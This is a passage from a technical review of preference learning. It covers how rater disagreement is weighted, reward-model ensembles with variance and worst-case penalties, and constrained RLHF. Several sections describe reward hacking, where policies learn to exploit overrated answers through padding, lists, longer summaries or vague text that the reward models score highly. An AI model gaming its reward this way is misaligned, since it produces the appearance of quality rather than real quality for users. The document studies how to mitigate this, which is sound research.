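| Ordinary labels, equal weights (DPO) | 43.7% |
| Ordinary labels, weighted by agreement | 42.5% |
| Ordinary labels, without judgments that raters marked as uncertain | 45.2% |
| Inferred labels, equal weights | 45.4% |
| Inferred labels, weighted by agreement (RGPO) | 46.6% |

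Weighting by agreement did not help on its own. The inferred labels provided more than half of RGPO's gain, and removing the 4% of judgments that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses worked almost as well. When Huang and colleagues added weighting to the inferred labels, the score rose by another 1.2 points, or six requests out of 500.

The benefit of the inferred labels is hard to interpret. RGPO discards many more pairs as ties than ordinary voting, so some of the gain may come from removing contested pairs rather than from correcting labels. If so, low agreement might be useful for identifying pairs to drop, even if it is a poor guide to how much to weight the remaining pairs.

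The experiment can't show whether a developer should optimize tone less than correctness. Both datasets rate several qualities, but RGPO used only the helpfulness ratings. Its weights vary from pair to pair within that one quality.

### Are difficult pairs worth keeping?

People often disagree because two answers are almost equally good, and researchers give opposite advice about such pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) warns of the risks of difficult examples. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that DPO works better on pairs with large score gaps than on pairs with small ones, but argues that difficult pairs contain useful information if training handles them separately. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps only the pairs with the smallest gaps.

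Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "gap". One is the difference between the scores a reward model gives the two answers. The other is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for them, which depend on how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the reference policy does. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, subtract the size of the policy's gap from the size of the reward model's gap. If the reward model separates two answers by 3 points and the policy separates them by 0.5, the result is 2.5, so the policy still has a lot to learn from the pair. If the policy already separates them by 2.8 points, the result is 0.2. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest values worked better than training on pairs selected by either gap alone.

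These gaps come from models, so they don't show whether people disagree. A pair can be difficult for a policy even if every rater would choose the same answer. Two groups of people can also disagree about a pair for which a reward model predicts a large gap.

Dimensions can also conflict even when raters agree. For example, everyone may agree that one answer is more accurate but less concise than another. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that DPO on a full dataset became much worse as such conflicts increased, while selecting pairs according to preferences on the separate dimensions kept performance stable. Reliable ratings on each dimension don't determine how to combine the dimensions when they conflict.

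### When raters want different things

Weighting labels by agreement makes sense if raters share a standard and a dissenting vote is weak evidence about it. But if the dissenter wants something different, her vote may accurately record that preference. The developer then has correct labels for two incompatible goals, and calling one set unreliable hides the need to choose between them.

*Diverging Preferences* supports this objection with a study of why raters disagreed. Its researchers examined contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded every apparent cause:

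| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better, and neither preference is a mistake. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of just under 0.6, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

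RGPO can treat this kind of disagreement as unreliability. If most raters prefer detailed answers, a rater who consistently prefers short ones will appear unreliable. If that rater opposes the majority nearly every time, the method will even treat their vote for a short answer as evidence that the long one is better. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference is a statistical summary and need not be the single correct answer, but RGPO still trains the policy toward it.

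Checking a dissenting label against other models doesn't easily show whether it is a mistake either. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. After training, the model still gave a higher score to the answer that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ambiguous examples. Some of the disputed labels may be errors, but the two models' rankings may also reflect a standard of helpfulness that the raters did not share.

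It is hard to tell from an ordinary reward model's scores when people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* trained a reward model on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings. The model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed on a winner, by 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and by 0.86 when most called a tie. Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. A reward model learns from patterns across many pairs, so it may apply a general preference for detail to cases where raters disagree about that preference.

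AI judges have the same weakness. With Arena-Hard's judging prompt, a judge chose a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of high-agreement pairs. RGPO's improvement on Arena-Hard therefore doesn't show whether people with less common tastes received better answers.

A reward model can represent disagreement if it predicts a range of scores instead of a single number. The model in *Diverging Preferences* predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose the average difference between two answers is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, about 90% of raters should call a tie. If it is 2, only 20% should call a tie and 45% should have a strong preference. A model that predicts only a single score can't distinguish raters who are mostly indifferent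 from raters who strongly disagree.

In tests, this approach identified contested pairs better than chance, but not reliably. Given a strongly contested pair and another pair from HelpSteer2, the best version identified the contested one 65% of the time, compared with slightly under half for ordinary reward models. That version was less accurate at predicting which answer raters preferred, at 65.9% compared with 68.3%. The mean-and-variance version kept its accuracy but identified the contested pair only 58% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* suggests removing contested pairs from training or handling them separately, but a detector this weak would miss many of them and flag many ordinary pairs.

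### What less pressure does to a minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example of what a developer can lose by combining everyone's preferences. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

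Suppose 80% of customers prefer answers that leave the grant out. The reward model learns to score answers that mention it log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points lower. If the reference policy mentions the grant in half of its answers, training reduces that share to 20% at λ = 1 and to about one in a million at λ = 0.1. Now suppose that leaving the grant out saves a wealthier student one unit of inconvenience but deprives a low-income student of ten units of benefit. The change makes customers worse off by 1.2 units on average, even though most of them prefer it.

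Comparison labels don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen at random, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. A mild preference shared by most people can therefore outweigh a serious need of a few. Raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

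Reducing pressure on this preference protects low-income students from the majority only to the extent that the reference policy already served them. Removing the preference from the reward leaves the rate of mentioning the grant where it was, whether the reference policy mentions it in half of its answers or in only 2%. In the 2% case, training at λ = 1 would lower the rate to 0.5%, so less pressure is still better for these students, but it can't give them an assistant that mentions the grant when they need it. The outcome depends on how often the starting model mentions the grant, and nobody chose that rate as a fair compromise between the two groups.

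Moderate optimization pressure is not a fair compromise between users who disagree. Suppose 70% of users like long answers and 30% like short ones, and the policy writes long answers 70% of the time without knowing which group a user belongs to. Users then get the length they want in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% if every answer is long. The minority gains, getting short answers 30% of the time instead of never, but the majority loses more in total. A policy that asked users what they wanted, or remembered it, could satisfy both groups, and it would need strong optimization to learn to do so.

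The case for caution is stronger when one side of a dispute is worried about serious harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, while others chose the answer that better resisted a harmful request. Their distributional reward model detected where these two goals conflicted. Penalizing answers whose predicted scores varied widely then made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

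The same rule could do harm in the admissions example. Information about the grant is very valuable to some students and useless to others, so its predicted value may vary widely, and the rule would then penalize it. Whether caution protects people depends on which outcome is worse for them, which the amount of disagreement doesn't measure.

Even methods designed for minority preferences sometimes give less weight to disagreement. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains on the preferences of minority groups but gives a pair less weight the more strongly a global reward model favors the answer the group rejected. This is meant to limit the influence of outliers while still learning the group's distinctive preferences. But a strong conflict with the global model could reflect either a labeling mistake or one of the values that most distinguish the group.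 Asking several members of the group to judge the same pair would help tell these apart, because members are unlikely to repeat the same mistake but should agree on a shared value.

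## Experiments with reward ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Vote counts show how divided raters were over answers they have seen. But during reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers that nobody has voted on, so developers need another way to tell which scores are unreliable. The usual approach is to score each new answer with an ensemble of reward models and lower the reward when their scores differ.

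### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers:

| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 |
| Answer B | 3.5, 1.0, 3.8, 0.9, 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.63 |

Coste and colleagues tested three ways to turn such scores into a single reward. Mean aggregation averages them and favors B by half a point. Worst-case aggregation takes the lowest score and favors A by a full point. Variance-penalized aggregation subtracts a multiple of the variance:

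reward = mean − c × variance

With c = 0.5, A gets 2.00 and B gets 1.69, so A wins. If c is below about 0.31, the penalty is too small to cancel B's lead.

The mean is a sensible estimate for an answer picked at random, and B may well be better. But the policy learns to write answers with high average scores, and some of those averages are high only because two or three models overrate the answer. Under worst-case aggregation, an answer gets too high a reward only if all five models overrate it, but the policy also misses some answers that really are better. The median protects against a single faulty model but doesn't help here, because three of the five models score B highly and B's median is 3.3.

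The cautious rules also need scores with a common zero point. A reward model's training loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so one model's scores can all be higher than another's. Suppose the two models that gave B low scores add 3 points to every score. They still rank A above B, but B's lowest score is now 3.3 while A's is 1.9, and A has the larger variance, so both cautious rules switch to B. The mean still favors B by half a point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

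Raw variances across reward models are hard to interpret because some of the variance may come from the models' different zero points. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that ten reward models' scores for the same answer had a median variance above 3.81 on every dataset tested. To account for the zero points, the paper also measures the variance of score differences, in which they cancel out.

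### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who reweights the reward models to make an answer look as bad as possible. The opponent starts from equal weights p and pays a cost for moving to other weights Q. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

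effective reward = minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + λ × KL(Q, p)]

Here the KL divergence compares two sets of weights, not two policies, and λ sets the price of reweighting. To find the minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−reward/λ) under the original weights, and let Q* be the weights proportional to p × exp(−reward/λ). The expression in brackets then equals

λ × KL(Q, Q*) − λ log Z

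KL divergence is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is −λ log Z, or

effective reward = −λ log E[exp(−reward/λ)]

where E is the average over the reward models. For answer B with λ = 1, the five exponentials average 0.173, which gives an effective reward of 1.76. The opponent has put 90% of the weight on the two models with low scores.

When λ is very large, reweighting costs too much and the effective reward approaches the mean. When λ is close to zero, reweighting is almost free, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus variance/(2λ), which is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2λ). For other distributions this is only an approximation:

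| λ | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, mean − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.03 | −5.64 |

At λ = 0.1, the approximation gives B a reward far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the approximation by default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%.

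The formula relates the rules to one another, but it is a doubtful guide to the right size for the penalty. One of Coste and colleagues' experiments used c = 0.1 with λ = 0.01, whereas the formula gives c = 50 for that λ. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the opponent and the policy for simplicity, though they acknowledge that the two could differ, and they report no experiments.

The same paper also derives a mirror image of the formula, λ log E[exp(reward/λ)], which raises a reward when it is uncertain. It does this by averaging the policy's usual multiplier over the possible rewards. With λ = 1, B scores 3.09, well above its mean, because a chance of a very good answer counts for more than an equal chance of a bad one. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't show that uncertainty should lower a reward. The reason to be cautious is that optimization tends to find the answers that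 reward models overrate.

### Early results

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules on ensembles of five reward models trained on identical simulated labels. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped. These percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on where zero falls on the gold reward scale. With flipped labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the worst-case or variance-penalized rule did not.

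Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of λ = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality, even with flipped labels, whereas a single reward model needed λ = 0.2. So when the errors are random, lowering the reward for particular answers can reduce quality much less than restraining the whole policy. The results changed little across most reasonable values of c, and four or five reward models were enough.

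Eisenstein and colleagues found more limits, partly because they used real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then trained each one five times on preference data. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 new answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first more than half the time. The models' rankings diverged further as the policy trained, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

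An ensemble works better when its members have different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining. The rule for combining the members' rewards mattered less, and taking the mean was usually among the best options. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward often fell with single models and shared-pretraining ensembles, but rarely with ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

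However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the ensemble members shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of answers in the helpfulness data, but in about half of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passages copied from the source. When the reward instead measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

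Raters' preferences explain only some of these changes. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so the labels contained no obvious preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles can capture uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

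These tests of shared errors used the mean, so they don't show directly that the cautious rules would fail too. But if five models score a padded answer at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, the worst-case score is close to the mean and there is almost no variance to penalize. For averaged ensembles, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, so independent errors disappear and a shared bias remains.

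### Newer methods

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, try to avoid the excessive caution of a pure worst-case rule. They maximize a weighted average of the ordinary objective and the worst case. They choose the worst reward model for the policy as a whole, not for each answer. They report better benchmark results than ordinary RLHF and greater stability in long training runs.

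Other methods build the caution into a single reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, then repeatedly use best-of-64 sampling to find answers that it scores highly. They train the model further to lower the scores of those answers relative to the reference policy's answers, while still training it to predict the original preferences well. If the search finds an overrated kind of answer that the preference data don't cover, this training can lower its score without making those predictions worse.

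They then optimized policies that summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. An AI judge compared the results with summaries written by people:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward did well at a KL divergence that most developers would consider dangerous. A strict KL budget would have ruled that policy out. But its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary method's with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism mainly served as a substitute for the penalty. The gain was larger on film reviews, where the model that provided the preference labels also supplied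 the true score. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 there, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the four sampled answers have an average score of 9. A concise answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which gives the concise answer −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Training would therefore discourage the concise answer, which is the better one, and encourage padding.

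Their reward model predicts a range for each answer's rating, and they use a separate set of ratings to adjust the ranges so that about 90% of ratings fall inside. A wide range counts as a large noise variance. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the signal variance, and then multiply each answer's update by

signal variance / (signal variance + that answer's noise variance)

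This has the same form as the reliability ρ but applies to a single answer. If all the answers in a group are equally uncertain, the full formula scales every update to √ρ times its usual size, which is 71% when ρ is 0.5. That is close to the proposal to match optimization pressure to reliability.

In the example, a wide range for the long answer would greatly reduce that answer's influence. But the concise answer would still get a negative update, because the method subtracts the ordinary average, which the long answer has raised to 9. A weighted average would address that part of the problem.

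Pan and colleagues tested how well the ranges identify reliable scores. Each method selected the half of the answers about which it was most certain, and the table shows how much of the variation in their ratings the method explained (R²):

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
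| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Predicted ranges | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The new method did best on all three datasets, but on two of them it only slightly outperformed the strongest alternative. The paper claims in its abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but its experiments test only the prediction of existing ratings, and it leaves policy training to future work. The method's ranges could also become unreliable once the policy produces answers unlike the ones they were adjusted on.

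The reward model may matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensemble and Bayesian methods and found that the model's size and initialization had the largest effects. Most earlier studies started from general language models, and the *RewardUQ* results suggest that many would have done better starting from a model already trained to predict rewards.

### Too little data or divided raters

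*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as a model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the data. For reward models, *RewardUQ* treats the variance of an ensemble as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement among raters is aleatoric, whether it comes from carelessness or from different values. An ensemble can therefore have low variance on a question that divides raters.

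Suppose 70% of raters prefer the warmer of two tones, and the developer collects n independent labels on this question. The learned score gap approaches log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, with a typical error of

1 / √(n × 0.7 × 0.3)

If each reward model trained on its own random sample of n labels, their estimates would differ by about this much:

| Labels | Typical error in the score gap | Chance that two raters agree |
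|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 58% |

With 10,000 labels and λ = 0.1, a penalty of variance/(2λ) lowers the warmer answer's score by only about 0.002 points, so it does almost nothing to stop the small λ from magnifying the 70–30 split.

The penalty can be larger where raters agree more. If 95% preferred the warmer tone, the typical error with 10,000 labels would be 0.046, about twice as large, because the size of the gap would depend on a small number of dissenting votes. The gap would also be larger, at 2.94, so the penalty would still have little effect. But a developer who read the variance as a measure of controversy would wrongly conclude that this question was the more controversial of the two.

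Random label errors are different because they make a reward harder to learn from a fixed amount of data. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the variance between reward models started much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones. The variance then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean reward, but only about 20% under a variance penalty, which kept the policy away from answers on which the models disagreed. For random errors, an ensemble's variance is a better guide than rater agreement because it also depends on how much data the developer has and should fall as labels accumulate.

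The five-model ensemble may still underestimate the error because its models trained on the same labels and could all learn the same labeling mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten identically trained reward models scored the same answers differently, and describes this as meaningful variance in learned preferences. But these differences don't correspond to different groups of raters, because all ten models had the same training data.

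Ensemble variance carries some information about errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of five models' predicted preference probabilities on 37,614 pairs of answers. The average variance was 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble disagreed with a simulated rater and 0.0057 where it agreed, or standard deviations of about 10 and 8 percentage points. This difference is too small for variance alone to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Because the rater was simulated, the comparison doesn't show whether variance is higher when people disagree.

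As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that compares the variance of a reward ensemble with human disagreement on the same preference pairs. *Diverging Preferences* comes close, but it tests single reward models and models that predict a distribution of ratings, not ensembles. The closest comparisons come from other tasks, and their results are mixed:

- In text classification, *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.16 between an ensemble's spread and disagreement over the labels. A measure of total uncertainty, which includes noise in the data, reached about 0.55.
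- For facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found a correlation with human disagreement of 0.586 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.657 for aleatoric uncertainty.
- On image benchmarks, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55 for the uncertainty of single models.

A model may be unsure about the same ambiguous cases that divide people, so ensemble variance and rater disagreement can be correlated even though they have different causes. A simple, direct test on preferences could use MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. Researchers could train ensembles on increasing amounts of its data and compare their variance on new pairs with the raters' votes. If variance decreased equally for unanimous and divided pairs as the data grew, a developer could not use the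 size of the variance to detect disagreement.

Detecting disagreement more directly requires a model trained to predict it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) modeled each annotator's labels separately, and the differences between the predicted labels tracked real disagreement better than standard uncertainty estimates did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) learns a mean and a standard deviation for the reward from split preference votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of rewards, and this distribution more often has several peaks when human ratings are strongly divided.

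Developers can also train an ensemble to represent disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models so that the share of models favoring an answer matches the share of raters who chose it. If 70% of raters prefer the warmer tone, about 70% of the ensemble should favor it, however many labels there are. Variance in this ensemble therefore reflects disagreement among raters, unlike variance in an ordinary ensemble. Scoring an answer by the lowest reward any model gives it would give a small group of raters something like a veto, whereas in Coste and colleagues' ensemble the same rule guards against a faulty reward model.

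*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures variance between models separately from variance between annotators and lowers the reward for both. A developer can then collect more labels when models disagree and find out what people want when annotators disagree. However, the method assumes that these variances limit how wrong the reward can be. If annotators and models share a bias, both variances can be close to zero while the reward is badly wrong. Penalizing annotator variance can also suppress answers that matter greatly to a few people, such as answers about the Pell Grant.

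## Setting a separate limit for each dimension

KL divergence measures change in the whole policy, which complicates matters for a developer who might want to give each dimension its own KL budget because some should be optimized less than others. A total of 3 nats doesn't show how much of the change was in tone and how much was in correctness. Dividing the total between them requires assumptions about how the dimensions relate to one another.

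### Dividing one KL budget

In the simplest case the division is exact. Suppose that each dimension's scores across the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the dimensions are independent. The best policy for a given λ multiplies each answer's probability by exp((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)/λ), where x is the score on a dimension and w its weight. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) calls this a linear exponential tilt. Its effect on one dimension is

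exp(−x²/2) × exp(wx/λ) = constant × exp(−(x − w/λ)²/2)

so the bell curve keeps its shape and its center moves from 0 to w/λ. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centers. The divergences of independent dimensions add up, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes for policies with normally distributed actions. Dimension i therefore moves by w_i/λ and uses (w_i/λ)²/2 of the budget. With λ = 0.3 and weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the dimensions move by 2 and 1 standard deviations and use 2 and 0.5 nats.

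In the earlier model with independent normal errors, moving a standardized proxy by one standard deviation raises true quality by √ρ standard deviations. If the developer values all dimensions equally, the best division of the budget K maximizes the sum of √ρ_i × m_i, where m_i is the movement on dimension i, while the sum of m_i²/2 equals K. A little more movement on dimension i adds √ρ_i of quality and uses m_i nats per unit of movement. At the best division, the ratio of quality gained to nats used is the same on every dimension, so m_i is proportional to √ρ_i and each dimension's share of the budget is proportional to ρ_i.

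Take correctness with a reliability of 0.8, tone with 0.4, and a budget of 3 nats:

| Nats for correctness | Nats for tone | Gain in correctness | Gain in tone | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.10 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.19 | 0 | 2.19 |

Dividing optimization pressure among the dimensions in proportion to their reliability works best, but it beats an equal division by less than 2%. Dropping tone loses far more than dividing equally does. With two dimensions, dropping one beats an equal division only if the dropped dimension is less than about 17% as reliable as the other.

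If true quality varies equally on both dimensions, adding up the raw ratings gives the third row. Noise makes the tone ratings vary more than the correctness ratings, so tone has more influence on the total and gets twice as much of the budget. Multiplying each rating by its ρ turns it into the best estimate of true quality, and adding up these estimates gives the first row.

How much the developer values each dimension matters more than its reliability, because the shares are proportional to the squared value times ρ. If a standard deviation of correctness is worth twice as much as one of tone, the shares are in the ratio of 4 × 0.8 for correctness to 0.4 for tone, or 8 to 1.

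These figures are only an illustration. In this model, more optimization never lowers quality, so the model can help in dividing a budget but not in choosing its size.

### When dimensions overlap

Real dimensions are rarely independent. If two standardized scores have a correlation of c, correctness moves by w₁/λ + c × w₂/λ, because some of the answers that score well on tone are also more correct. The total divergence becomes

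KL = [(w₁/λ)² + (w₂/λ)² + 2c(w₁/λ)(w₂/λ)] / 2

If the correlation is 0.5, the weights from the first row of the table move correctness by 2.71 instead of 2 and tone by 2.41 instead of 1.41. The divergence rises from 3 nats to 4.41. The additional 1.41 nats come from the last term, which depends on both dimensions, and any rule for dividing it between them would be arbitrary.

The overlap also weakens the developer's control. Even if tone had a weight of zero, it would still move by a full standard deviation as a side effect of optimizing correctness. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are almost perfectly correlated, so removing one of them would leave nearly the same pressure on both. A smaller weight reduces the direct pressure on a dimension but doesn't cap how far its score moves. To limit that, the developer has to track each score during training.

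### Holding each score at its best level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the limit on the scores. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The gold score was an average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety.

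They first trained policies on each of the two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell each time, and they call the turning point the proxy point. Next they fitted a surface to the gold scores at different combinations of the two rewards. Because the rewards were correlated, the surface peaked at a different combination from the one given by the two separate proxy points. Measuring each dimension's limit alone can therefore give the wrong limits for training on both.

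The constrained training keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. A learned weight, or multiplier, enforces each requirement. It rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while the reward is above it. In the version that requires each reward to equal its proxy point, the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes an excessive reward back down.

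Two versions achieved the best gold scores. One held both rewards at their targets, and the other treated the targets as minimums. The second scored slightly lower, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point. A third version, the closest to the cap described at the start, maximized the rewards with the proxy points as ceilings. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their comparison with ordinary training was fair in the number of tuning runs, with ten to tune the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets also held up better than fixed weights.

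Setting the targets 10% lower made the gold score rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10% higher led to overoptimization. The targets from the joint surface worked better than the two separate ones.

This is good evidence that different rewards can need different limits, at least on one small task. It doesn't show that agreement between raters can set those limits. Moskovitz and colleagues found them by measuring the gold score many times, and neither reward had human raters whose agreement could have predicted the result. They reduced the work with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, guided by occasional gold evaluations. The search performed well, although in some runs it settled on a local optimum. They tested only two dimensions, and the search would be much harder with ten.

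A limit on a score can also fail to limit the harm. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter policy with a single reward. The proxy reward stayed near its threshold as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. A policy can keep the same score while replacing useful content with padding that the reward model scores just as highly.

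Learned multipliers can also make training cycle without settling, because the policy and the multipliers keep adjusting to each other. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple problem in which one number increases in proportion to a second, while the second decreases in proportion to the first. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves the pair about 0.5% further from the balance point, so after 1,000 updates the distance has grown more than a hundredfold. The KL penalty makes real training more stable, but the usual guarantees still cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, and a developer releases the last one. Their method corrects each update with a prediction of the next. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one if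 the policy can be any probability distribution, and to somewhere near it if the policy is a neural network.

### Dropping the criteria a judge cannot apply consistently

*RAR²* (2026), the method from Tencent and its university partners, comes closest to tying optimization to measured reliability. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and an AI judge marks each answer pass or fail five times on each rubric criterion. Suppose half of all the verdicts on a criterion are passes. If eight answers pass all five times and the other eight fail all five times, the criterion separates the answers perfectly. If every answer passes two or three times, the differences between answers are no larger than chance would produce. One verdict per answer wouldn't distinguish these cases, because about half the answers would pass in either one.

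The method fits a Beta–Binomial model to these counts. Each answer has its own probability of passing, which varies across answers according to a Beta distribution, and the five verdicts are independent draws with that probability. If μ is the average pass probability and φ the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, the variance of an answer's average verdict over k draws is

μ(1 − μ) × [φ + (1 − φ)/k]

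The φ term comes from stable differences between answers, and the other term comes from the judge's inconsistency. The stable share, ρ, follows the Spearman–Brown formula. With five verdicts, ρ is at least one half when φ is at least one sixth.

Sixteen answers are too few to estimate φ precisely, so the method starts from a prior distribution that favors low values and calculates the probability that ρ is at least one half. It keeps a criterion if that probability is 0.55 or more. The method repeats this test for each group of answers, so a criterion dropped at one step can return later.

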